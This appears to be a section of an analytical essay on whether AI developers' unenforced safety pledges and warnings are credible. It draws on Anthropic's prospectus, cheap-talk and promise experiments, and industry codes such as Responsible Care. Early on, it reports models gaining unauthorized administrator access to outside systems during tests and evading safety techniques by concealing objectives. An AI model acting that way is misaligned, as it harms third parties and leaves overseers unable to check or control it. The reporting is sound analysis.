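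Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In the best-known sentence, which ABC News quotes in full in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic says that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." The sentence is true as long as someone at Anthropic is worried. It gives no probability and does not commit the company to a view of its own.

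Anthropic's leaders and staff have been blunter outside the IPO filing. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Reuters, 2026) cites an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, of more than 10% within the next decade. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that Anthropic is playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz thinks the company wants to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

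The difference is greatest on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it must be pursued "very carefully, if at all." Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as Anthropic telling investors that self-improvement is the core of its business plan and that it will lose to its rivals without it. A company could hold both views if it thought self-improvement was dangerous but saw no alternative. Still, a legislator who read only the essay would probably overestimate how willing Anthropic is to give up self-improvement.

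Mowshowitz found that the prospectus, like the essay, commits Anthropic to outside evaluators but not to slowing down unilaterally. Readers who had taken "We must slow the pace" as a promise that Anthropic would slow down alone could have learned otherwise from either document.

Parts of the prospectus are more alarming than a general warning because they describe specific events. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Amodei's essay had mentioned incidents at Anthropic only briefly, describing them as similar to the attack on Hugging Face but less severe.

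Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Nolan quotes the company as saying that its ability to measure how well the models are aligned "may decline" as a result. This statement is more useful than the one about existential risk because it concerns the company's own models and safeguards, and because few customers would pay extra for a model whose maker was becoming less able to check it.

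A prospectus is a poor guide to harms that will not cost investors money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the filing covers what AI could cost Anthropic's shareholders, not the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. He found that it mentions overreliance on AI only once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He also quotes its warning that Anthropic's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation." If that is right, even the essays could cost Anthropic money, which gives it a reason to be more guarded in future.

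The prospectus and the essays are both public, so neither is a private message in the theory's sense. They act as separate channels only because most people read what is written for them, and few regulators will read 69,800 words about risks to shareholders. Sales meetings and closed-door talks with legislators are closer to private messages, and outsiders know much less about them. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, on a forum for effective altruists, summarizes a post that accuses Anthropic of opposing independent agencies, whistleblower protections and enforcement before harm occurs, while presenting itself in public as a supporter of robust oversight. These are a critic's allegations, but they describe the kind of inconsistency that private talks make possible.

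The same public fact can be welcome to one audience and unwelcome to another. OpenAI warned of Astra's hacking ability in August and advertised its capability in September. Customers were paying for a capability that regulators had reason to worry about.

### Staff, investors and a promise to slow down

Recruits are an important audience for safety pledges. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. If he is right, a company benefits when recruits believe its pledges, so a less careful company would also want to be believed.

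Recruits may also hear a stronger promise than the company made. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports a critic's account that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the Responsible Scaling Policy "binds them to a mast." The policy had always allowed Anthropic to change its commitments if other developers did not match them. The account is second-hand, but any employees who joined believing the commitments were fixed would have misunderstood the policy.

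A second audience could make such promises more believable. Suppose recruits prefer a developer that will delay a dangerous model, while investors prefer one that will release it. The table shows what each kind of developer gains or loses when an audience identifies it correctly rather than mistaking it for the other kind.

| The developer is | Recruits | Investors | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
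| Careful | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Racing | −3 | +4 | +1 |

In private, a racing developer would tell recruits that it was careful, and a careful developer would tell investors that it was racing. In public, where recruits and investors hear the same statement, both developers do best by being honest. A racing developer that pretended to be careful would win over recruits but lose more with investors. If investors also liked caution, pretending would please both audiences, and the public pledge would carry no information. A promise to delay could therefore be believable partly because investors dislike delay.

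On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). If investors were rewarding caution, a developer racing its rivals would have less reason to fear promising it.

But the rise is consistent with several beliefs. Investors may have thought that the delay made an expensive accident less likely. Or they may have inferred that the next model was so powerful that it needed extra security, in which case they were rewarding capability rather than caution. If the delay itself reduced the company's value by 2%, and either belief raised it by 9%, the shares would rise 7%, so the price change alone can't show which belief was responsible.

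Investors also had other news to react to. In the same essay, Amodei proposed new legislation, including a limit on recursive self-improvement that would apply to Anthropic's rivals. He also said the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Over the weekend, people in the industry had circulated rumors that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumors, and some experts thought they were exaggerated, but a trader who believed them would have had a reason to buy unrelated to the delay.

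The shares were volatile as well. On their first day of trading, November 19, they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, a fall of 13%, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). If the shares typically moved by about 5% a day, a move of 7% or more in either direction would happen by chance on about 16% of days. Nobody could estimate the typical movement well, since the shares had traded on only six days before the announcement. Researchers could learn more by studying several delays that different companies announced without other news, and subtracting the whole market's movement from that of each company's shares. They could also look at rivals' shares, which should fall if investors think a delay reveals a powerful model.

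### Whether the warnings are marketing

Investors may hear danger as a sign of power, which is also the basis of a common accusation that developers warn about their models in order to sell them. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to people who make this accusation. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as too dangerous to release publicly, and two months later it released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards. The warning was also good advertising for Fable, because it implied that customers had been waiting for something dangerously good.

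In the first example, a developer with a weak model gains 1 from investors by pretending the model is powerful but loses 2 with regulators. If it instead gained 3 from investors and customers, the developer would claim to have a powerful model whether or not it had one, so its warnings would carry no information. The accusation is therefore strongest where warnings attract buyers and regulators do little in response.

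After someone found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It also argued that the weaknesses the government had seen were minor and that other public models could find them. That argument concerned one technique, so it does not contradict Anthropic's warnings about Mythos, but it does show the incentive in the theory. Once the government was ready to restrict the model, Anthropic had a reason to stress that the danger was small. The episode also gave every developer a reason to expect that dramatic warnings can reduce its sales.

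The prospectus gives another reason to doubt that the warnings are mainly advertising. If Anthropic thought that talk of extinction attracted investors, it could have dwelt on the subject there, but Mowshowitz found that the company played it down. Its lawyers may simply have preferred guarded language, but that also suggests that the company saw the subject as a liability. Investors' willingness to buy the shares despite the warnings does not show that the warnings attracted them.

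Stratechery's own view is that Anthropic believes what it says, but that its safety policies keep turning out to be good for business. For example, Anthropic announced that it would keep all Fable usage data for 30 days to stop people from getting around its safeguards. Stratechery notes that this data would also be very valuable for training, although Anthropic said it would not train on it. Anthropic also planned to make Fable less useful for building rival models, without telling the affected users. It later decided instead to send such requests to a weaker model and tell the users.

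Sincere warnings are not necessarily informative, because people who come to believe whatever helps their company will give the same warnings whether or not the danger is real. An outsider should therefore give more weight to warnings that are bad for business. The State of AI quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", which is hard to explain as advertising. The resignation of his colleague Jacob Coxon over safety concerns is also hard to explain that way. Both are evidence that people with inside knowledge take the danger seriously, though neither proves that they are right about it.

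Critics also accuse developers of exaggerating the danger to get regulation that suits them. If complying with a law costs $100 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 20% for one with $500 million. The larger company might therefore want legislators to believe in the danger even if it did not. California's law limits this advantage because its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

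Amodei acknowledges the accusations of hype and regulatory capture, and replies that Anthropic has tried to put prudence before profit. He later wrote that it had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. These statements are cheap talk unless the company shows what it gave up. His proposal for a waiting period is a better reply. He wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, which would constrain the activity that Mowshowitz identifies as the core of Anthropic's business plan. But a limit that slows everyone equally also protects whoever is ahead, and the waiting period that Anthropic plans to try by itself is only 14 days.

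The claim that Anthropic lobbied against strict rules fits a company that wants rules it can easily comply with better than it fits the simplest version of the accusation, in which a large developer wants heavy regulation to crush smaller rivals. Outsiders could tell these motives apart by comparing the developer's public warnings with its position on each clause of a bill, and checking whether the clauses it supports would cost it more than its rivals. They would need to see what its lobbyists say in private, which would also let the public hear what legislators hear.

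## Laboratory experiments on costless messages and promises

Outsiders cannot measure a developer's bias, and they seldom learn what it knew when it made a statement. In a laboratory, experimenters set the bias themselves and know the truth behind every message, so they can check whether people send and interpret messages as the theory predicts. The participants are usually students playing for small sums.

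### Reports when interests diverge

*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995) reports the first direct test of Crawford and Sobel's interval model. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) describe the design in a survey. Each sender saw a number from 1 to 4 and sent a message naming one number or several neighboring ones, such as "2 or 3." The receiver then chose a number. Four senders and four receivers played twelve rounds, changing partners at random. As the interests of senders and receivers diverged, messages became less informative and receivers matched the true number less often, although the change in matching was weak between neighboring levels of divergence.

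Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, point out that receivers in that experiment were often indifferent between two choices, which made it hard to tell one equilibrium from another. They ran a sharper test, with mostly Los Angeles undergraduates as subjects. Each sender saw one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and told the receiver which it was, truthfully or not. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9 and earned most by matching the true one. The sender earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded the true number by a fixed amount, called the bias. No two people played each other more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

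Dividing the biases by 10 puts them roughly on the 0-to-1 scale used earlier. A bias of 4 becomes about 0.4, well above 1/4, the limit beyond which only babbling is possible. The table uses correlations to compare the results with the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 means that two numbers rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they show no such relation.

| Bias | Truth and message: theory | Truth and message: actual | Message and choice: theory | Message and choice: actual | Truth and choice: theory | Truth and choice: actual |
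|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Messages carried less information each time the bias grew, as the theory predicts. But with the three larger biases, senders revealed more, and receivers relied more on the messages, than the theory allows. Economists call this overcommunication, and Blume, Lai and Lim report that experimenters have found it since the earliest studies.

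Senders often exaggerated even though they overcommunicated. When the bias was 4, a sender who said "5" had actually seen a 5 only 29% of the time. In 44% of cases she had seen a 1 and was asking for the response she wanted. The average true number behind the message was 3.25, so the message was exaggerated but still useful. The reported frequencies imply that a receiver who took "5" literally would have earned about 70 points on average, while one who marked it down to 3 would have earned about 80.

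Many receivers did not make the right correction. With a bias of 4, receivers averaged 65.8 points, less than the 71.6 they could have expected by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Their trust benefited the senders who were misleading them, who averaged 36.9 points instead of the 29.5 they would have expected if receivers had ignored every message.

The same thing happened in a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, which Blume, Lai and Lim also describe. Sellers knew whether an asset was of low, medium or high quality, and buyers did not. Many buyers believed sellers' optimistic claims and often paid more than the asset was worth, although theory predicts that buyers will be too suspicious to trade, whatever sellers say. Trade increased, but mainly because buyers overpaid. Investors listening to a developer describe its next model are in much the same position as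 these buyers.

The theory is less accurate about the form that messages take. In *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) conclude from 25 years of evidence that less information gets through as preferences diverge, but that there is little or no support for the particular equilibrium the theory predicts. This weakens the case for reading a developer's two or three capability levels as the intervals of Crawford and Sobel's model. A company with a larger bias will probably reveal less, but nobody can use the model to work out where the company's categories should begin and end.

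### Why people say and believe too much

One explanation is limited strategic reasoning, in which people think only a few steps ahead, whereas the theory assumes that everyone follows the argument to its end. Suppose the true number is 1 and the bias is 4, so the sender would like the receiver to choose 5. A naive sender says "1" and a naive receiver believes her. A sender who expects to be believed says "5." A receiver who expects this subtracts 4 from whatever he hears, and a sender who expects the subtraction says "9." Because 9 is the highest number she can name, she would also say "9" if the true number were higher, so her message conveys nothing.

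Cai and Wang fit about three-quarters of their participants into one of these types. Only a few senders were naive, and most were one or two steps beyond that. Such a mixture makes messages partly informative. It also explains why the extra information did not reliably improve decisions, since trusting receivers often met exaggerating senders and suspicious receivers sometimes met honest ones.

People may instead tell the truth because they dislike lying or care about the listener. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. Two people in the same role formed a team and exchanged advice, so the experimenters could read their reasoning. In the main game, the sender knew whether a color was blue or green, and theory predicted that her message would carry no information. Participants also reported private information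 in another task, where there was nobody to mislead.

Honesty in the solitary task was only weakly linked to honesty in the game, which is evidence against a general dislike of lying as the cause of overcommunication. The experimenters also told participants whether the current round would count towards their opponent's pay. Participants communicated the same way in either case, so concern for the opponent seems to have mattered little. Most of the truthful messages were the sender's best move, given what she expected the receiver to do.

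Wang, Spezio and Camerer tracked senders' eyes and found that their pupils dilated more when they told bigger lies. Blume, Lai and Lim note that the dilation could come from guilt about deceiving others or from the mental effort of doing so.

If limited reasoning is the main cause, overcommunication should shrink when people understand the game better. *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication with Taiwanese participants, supports this. Participants played both a game with five possible numbers and a simpler one with three, and their behavior was closer to the theory in the simpler game.

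The evidence on whether behavior changes with practice is mixed. Cai and Wang found no clear learning over 31 rounds. In an experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle, some messages still carried information after 40 rounds where theory predicts they would not, although by then almost all senders were either asking for what suited them best or imitating someone in a better position. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with hidden biases competed to influence one receiver, and their exaggeration grew over time until communication broke down.

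Some recent work found less communication than usual. Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025) ran experiments, reported in *Strategic Information Transmission and Social Preferences*, in which the players' interests sometimes conflicted and sometimes coincided. Senders deceived receivers even when they had no conflict of interest, apparently because they cared about how the money was divided. Overcommunication is therefore common but not universal. A company that mainly wants to stay ahead of its rivals might likewise mislead them about a danger even when they would all gain from the truth.

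### Promises between strangers

Promise experiments usually give one person a chance to profit by betraying another. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) used a game with two players, A and B. If A declines to form a partnership, each gets $5. If A agrees, B can take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives A a five-in-six chance of $12. An A who gets nothing can't tell whether B took the $14 or rolled and was unlucky. A selfish B takes the $14, and an A who expects this refuses the partnership.

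In some sessions, B could first write A a message in his own words. Written promises greatly increased cooperation, although nobody could enforce them and the two never played again. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment under a double-blind procedure to test whether B behaved well because the experimenters were watching, and found results statistically indistinguishable from the original's.

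The wording of a promise greatly affects whether it works. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced the free-form message with a ready-made promise that B could send or not. People behaved much as they did when they could send no message. The joint text that sixteen AI companies signed in Seoul resembles the ready-made promise more than a free-form message, so the success of free-form promises is weak evidence that the Seoul text carries information.

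Charness and Dufwenberg explain the effect of promises by guilt. In their model, B feels worse about taking the money if he thinks A was counting on him. Let *τ* be B's estimate of how likely A thinks it is that he will cooperate, and let *γ* be his sensitivity to guilt. If he cooperates, A expects $10 on average, so B cooperates when

14 − *γ* × 10*τ* < 10,

or when *γ* × *τ* is above 0.4. Someone with a sensitivity of 0.5 will cooperate only if he thinks A is more than 80% confident in him. If a promise raises that estimate from 60% to 90%, he keeps it, and he does so because he thinks A believed it. This is a self-committing promise of an unusual kind, since belief changes the speaker's feelings and not his income.

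Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested whether people keep promises out of guilt or simply because they want to keep their own word. His 192 participants exchanged short messages in pairs before learning which of the two would decide how to divide the money. The decider then faced B's choice, with payoffs in euros. In half of the pairs, Vanberg replaced the decider's partner with someone from another pair. He told the decider but not the partner about the switch, and let the decider read the new partner's earlier conversation. A partner who had received a promise from somebody else therefore had the same reason to expect cooperation as one who had received it from the decider.

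| | Same partner | New partner, who had received a promise from someone else | New partner, who had received no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider had made a promise | 73% cooperated | 54% | 52% |
| Decider had made no promise | 52% | 54% | 56% |

Deciders estimated that their partners' hopes were almost equally high whether the promise was the decider's own or someone else's. If guilt about disappointing people explained the whole effect, deciders should have honored other people's promises about as often as their own. But they honored them 54% of the time, and people behaved no worse when there was no promise to honor. Vanberg concludes that people value keeping their own promises in itself.

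The table also shows that people who made promises were no kinder in general. When deciders met a new partner who had received someone else's promise, 54% cooperated, whether or not they had made a promise themselves. The promises gave ordinary people a reason to behave better towards one particular person, but did not, in the terms used earlier, separate careful people from careless ones. Few participants made no promise, so a modest difference in character could have gone unnoticed.

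Other evidence suggests that a promise can bind the speaker even if it has no effect on the listener. In *Promises as Commitments* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2012), each message had a 50% chance of not arriving, in which case the other player received a blank sheet. Even when their messages didn't arrive, people who had written a promise were significantly more likely to act in a trustworthy way than those who had not. Trustworthy people writing more promises could also explain this difference, but Vanberg's results make that explanation less likely.

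The weaker effect of ready-made promises is harder to reconcile with this view. If people just wanted to keep their word, a standard form should work as well as a personal note, which is partly why Charness and Dufwenberg still favor guilt as the explanation. But perhaps people feel bound only by promises in their own words. The experiments consistently show that personal promises can change behavior, but they don't settle why.

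### Stated plans when both sides can gain

People also rely on stated plans when cooperation would benefit both sides. In the stag hunts Crawford surveyed, players almost never reached the better outcome without talking. They reached it 53% of the time when one player could announce a plan and 90% when both could. This is encouraging for developers' joint pledges, as long as each company would prefer to hold back if the others did.

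Players announced the cooperative plan just as often in the version of the game with Aumann's problem, where announcements deserve less trust because speakers want to be believed whether or not they plan to cooperate. The number of companies that have made a pledge is therefore weak evidence that it can be believed.

Talk can also benefit the speaker more than the listener. In games where the players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, an announcement by one player raised the rate of coordination from 41% to 95%, almost always on the outcome the speaker preferred. When both players could make announcements, the rate was only 55%.

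Messages from someone outside the game can also help players coordinate. In an experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio, a nonbinding public suggestion of an efficient and fair outcome raised coordination from 40% to 98%. Suggestions of inefficient or unfair outcomes worked no more than a quarter of the time. A regulator or standards body might be able to coordinate developers in this way, but only on a plan that each developer would want to follow if the others did.

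Lafky and colleagues also had their teams play a game about stated intentions in which theory predicts no communication. They found no overcommunication in this game, though they had found it when the same people reported private information. Without a personal promise or a shared interest, an announcement of future conduct may be as uninformative as theory predicts.

### What each explanation predicts for a company

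Each explanation for honesty without enforcement implies a different forecast of how a developer will behave once keeping its pledge becomes expensive or its leaders leave.

| Explanation | What restrains the speaker | As the gain from breaking a pledge grows | After new leaders take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of lying | Discomfort at saying something she believes is false | No further effect if she meant the pledge when she made it | None, because the new leaders told no lie |
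| Wish to keep one's word | Discomfort at going back on a promise | Fails once the gain outweighs the discomfort | None, unless they make the promise their own |
| Guilt | The thought of letting down people who relied on her | May last if the harm to those people grows too | Some, because people still rely on the pledge |
| Limited strategic reasoning | Not seeing how to profit from misleading people | Weakens, because the company can pay for better advice | Depends on how shrewd they are |

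The forecasts differ most when the stakes are high. Suppose a person would give up $10 to avoid breaking her word. She will resist the gain of $4 in Charness and Dufwenberg's game, but not a gain of $1 million. In their guilt model, multiplying every payment by a million changes nothing, because the harm to the other player grows as fast as the temptation. Guilt could even grow faster than the temptation for a developer, since a catastrophe would harm the public far more than the company could gain. But the model assumes that executives would feel a million times worse about a million times as much harm, and an experiment with $14 at stake cannot test that.

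People who dislike lying may be vague to avoid it. Blume, Lai and Lim describe an experiment by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters in which one player knew whether the value of a joint project was low, intermediate or high. When only precise messages were available, informed players with an intermediate project often lied and called it high. When they could also use vague messages, they used those instead. Their partners could have worked out that vague wording meant an intermediate project, but generally didn't. Similarly, a company whose staff hate to lie may publish safety frameworks with fewer false statements and more vague ones, and readers may not notice what the vague ones conceal.

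Organizations also make it easier to mislead. One person may test a model, a lawyer may edit the report and an executive may sign it. If each passes on a slightly more reassuring version of what they heard, none of them need feel that they have lied. But dividing the work can also make deception harder, because anyone who knows the truth might object.

The experiments with teams suggest that groups can mislead people without lying. According to Lafky and colleagues, Sutter (2009) found that a significant share of senders told the literal truth because they expected the receiver to disbelieve it. Similarly, a developer that expected the public to dismiss its warnings as marketing could warn truthfully about a danger in order to leave readers less worried than they should be.

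### From a few euros to billions of dollars

Vanberg's deciders could gain €4 by breaking a promise they had made a few minutes earlier to one person, who had usually made the same promise to them. A developer makes its pledge to millions of people who have promised it nothing, and it may have to keep that pledge years later, with billions of dollars at stake. We therefore cannot assume that a company's pledge raises the chance of good behavior from 52% to 73%, or by any other particular amount.

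The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to AI developers than their size. Experimenters have repeatedly found, in games with different payoffs, numbers and partners, that people reveal less as their interests diverge. This should also hold when the stakes are higher, because people with more to gain from being believed have more reason to mislead. Outsiders can therefore expect a developer's reports to become less informative as competition increases its bias, but they can't predict by how much.

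Overcommunication is less likely to carry over in full to AI developers. Students are new to these games, while developers employ lawyers, lobbyists and communications staff who communicate strategically for a living. Most people who read developers' reports are amateurs. If developers behave as the theory predicts and readers are as trusting as the students in Los Angeles were, readers will lose more by believing the reports than the students did.

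Vanberg's switched partners are the closest these experiments come to a change of leadership, and they suggest that a promise loses its force when somebody else has to keep it. If there were an even chance that a successor would make the decision, the 73% rate of cooperation would fall to about 64%. The comparison is imperfect because a stranger who reads someone else's conversation has no duty to honor it, while a new chief executive takes over a company whose name is still on the pledge. She may feel bound by it, or her staff may insist on it. Outsiders could learn more by asking a new leader to restate her predecessor's promises in her own words and noting which ones she leaves out.

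## Unenforced statements in other industries

Good evidence on cheap talk is scarcer outside the laboratory. The clearest is from online bargaining, where talk is informative. Corporate pledges have a much worse record.

### Round prices on eBay

Sellers on eBay can post a fixed price and invite offers below it. In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) found that items listed at a multiple of $100 receive offers 8 to 12% lower than items listed at nearby, more precise prices, but are 15 to 25% more likely to sell. An earlier draft describes 10.5 million listings of collectibles such as coins and stamps, priced between $50 and $550. Round-priced items also sold 10 to 14 days sooner; the average sale took 39 days.

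Roundness is cheap talk because a seller who asks $200 could just as easily ask $203. Buyers take the round figure as a sign that the seller will accept less. A seller who cared only about the price would never want buyers to think so, but sellers also care whether the item sells. The table uses invented figures that fit the results. A seller's gain from a sale is the price minus what the unsold item is worth to her. The unsold item is worth less to her if she is too impatient to wait for another buyer.

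| Asking price | Chance of sale | Price after bargaining | Expected gain if the unsold item is worth $50 | Expected gain if it is worth $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 24% | $140 | $21.60 | $9.60 |
| $203 | 20% | $155 | $21.00 | $11.00 |

Impatient sellers do better with a round price and patient sellers do better with a precise one, so neither type wants to be mistaken for the other.

Sellers' later behavior fits this account. Among sellers who received similar offers, those with round prices accepted more often and made lower counteroffers. Buyers seem to know this, since they were more likely to click on round-priced items in search results. According to NBER's *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* (2020), earlier researchers had attributed the low offers to psychological biases and advised negotiators to avoid round numbers. That advice doesn't account for the better chance of a sale,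 and even very experienced sellers use round prices.

Round-priced items might also be worse in ways that buyers can see and researchers cannot. Backus and colleagues tested this with British listings that also appeared on eBay's American site, which converts prices into dollars. A price of exactly £200 looks round to a British buyer but not to an American one, and both see the same photograph. At that price, roundness lowered British offers by about £6 more than American ones. The main results would suggest a larger difference, so quality may explain part of the effect found there. But Americans could see the price in pounds once they clicked on an item, so the test probably understates the effect of roundness.

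Round prices on eBay work as a signal because buyers respond to them partly in ways that patient sellers dislike. A safety pledge that brings only goodwill has no such drawback for a careless developer. Buyers can also learn what round prices mean from many sales, much as traders can compare a central bank's announcements with later changes in the exchange rate.

### The chemical industry's shared code

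Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched in 1989, is much closer to a safety framework. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government distrust or consider unsafe. Having a code is therefore partly a sign that an industry has a bad reputation.

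Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. They had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases," for example, but each company chose how much to reduce and how. A company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year, and nobody outside had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

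King and Lenox used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and type of production, so that a plant did not count as badly run just because it was large or in a dirty industry.

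Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. The estimates imply that a firm with a 9% chance of belonging in 1990 would have had about a 12% chance if its emissions were one standard deviation worse. Larger and better-known firms, and those in dirtier sectors, also belonged more often. Many members had joined the association before the code existed, so their membership is weak evidence of why a firm would sign a pledge. But firms that joined between 1991 and 1996, knowing they would have to adopt the code, were also dirtier than their peers.

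Membership did not predict faster improvement either. After controlling for size, sector and past emissions, King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than other firms. With a further control for fixed differences between firms, the gap was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. This second test is weak because it relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The evidence that the code failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

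Non-members improved faster after 1990 than they had before, while members improved no faster. Someone who looked only at members could easily have missed this difference. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a typical member could truthfully have reported great progress since adopting the code. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If so, the code reduced pollution by exposing non-members to scrutiny from which it shielded members.

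In 2002, an industry representative told Duke University's student newspaper that a modernized management system had replaced the program's old codes, and that members now had to follow a security program with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). King concludes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

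### Promises to police oneself

Some American industrial plants have individually promised to look for and disclose their own violations of environmental law. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to keep these promises when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records also made these promises, but were significantly less likely to keep them.

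Toffel and Short's companion paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether the promises predicted pollution. On average, plants that made one later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But the evidence was strong only among plants with clean records, and there was none among plants with a history of problems. A promise therefore gave outsiders information beyond the plant's record only if that record was already good.

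Suppose plants with clean records have a 10% yearly chance of a toxic release, which falls to 5% among those that promise to police themselves. Plants with bad records have a 20% chance whether or not they promise. If half of the plants that promise and half of those that don't have clean records, the average risk is 12.5% with a promise and 15% without. Lowering a plant's estimated risk by 2.5 points because it made a promise would then be too small an adjustment for plants with clean records and too large for the others.

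Regulators seem to have avoided this mistake. They reduced their scrutiny of plants that promised to police themselves, but Toffel and Short found clear evidence of a reduction only for plants with clean records. Rewarding a promise with less scrutiny is still risky, because close scrutiny helps make plants keep their promises. In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, an account of the research, Short suggests that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs."

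The finding about threats matches the theory, in which punishing silence pushes careless companies to make pledges. When a regulator is about to punish a plant, the company running it may make a promise only to escape the punishment.

### The Business Roundtable's statement

On August 19, 2019, the chief executives of 181 large companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an American business group, saying that a corporation should serve its workers, communities and other stakeholders as well as its shareholders. The statement created no enforceable duties. Two teams have since compared the signatories' behavior with that of other companies and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

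*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2024) found no sign that signatories treated stakeholders better than other firms did, before or after signing. The paper compared 141 listed signatories with 3,961 other firms, weighted to resemble the signatories in size, growth, debt and other financial traits, and controlled for industry. In 2018 and 2020, signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have been penalized for breaking the law in a given year (roughly 65% compared with 44%). The gap was 14.3 points for labor violations and 10.8 for environmental ones. Signatories' own operations and the energy they bought also produced more carbon emissions per dollar of revenue.

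None of these gaps narrowed after 2019. An outsider who knew a company's earlier violations would therefore have learned nothing about its later ones from the fact that it signed, while an outsider who didn't know about the earlier violations should have become more suspicious. The 59 companies that signed later did not differ from non-signatories, though the group is too small to show much. The original signatories took a greater risk than the later ones, since nobody yet knew how investors would react, but they had worse records. This counts against the idea that only a sincere company would go first.

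Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, argue that the statement works as a signal because insincere signatories run a greater risk of public shaming. They show that signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signatories also had higher scores from Refinitiv, a firm that rates companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Signing predicted further improvement in the scores for treatment of employees and communities.

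Both teams find that ratings agencies give signatories higher scores, but they disagree about what the scores measure. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite evidence that ESG scores rise with the amount of information a company volunteers and are unrelated to its emissions or its record of breaking the law. If so, a company that publishes a lot will sign statements and score well, whether or not it treats anyone better.

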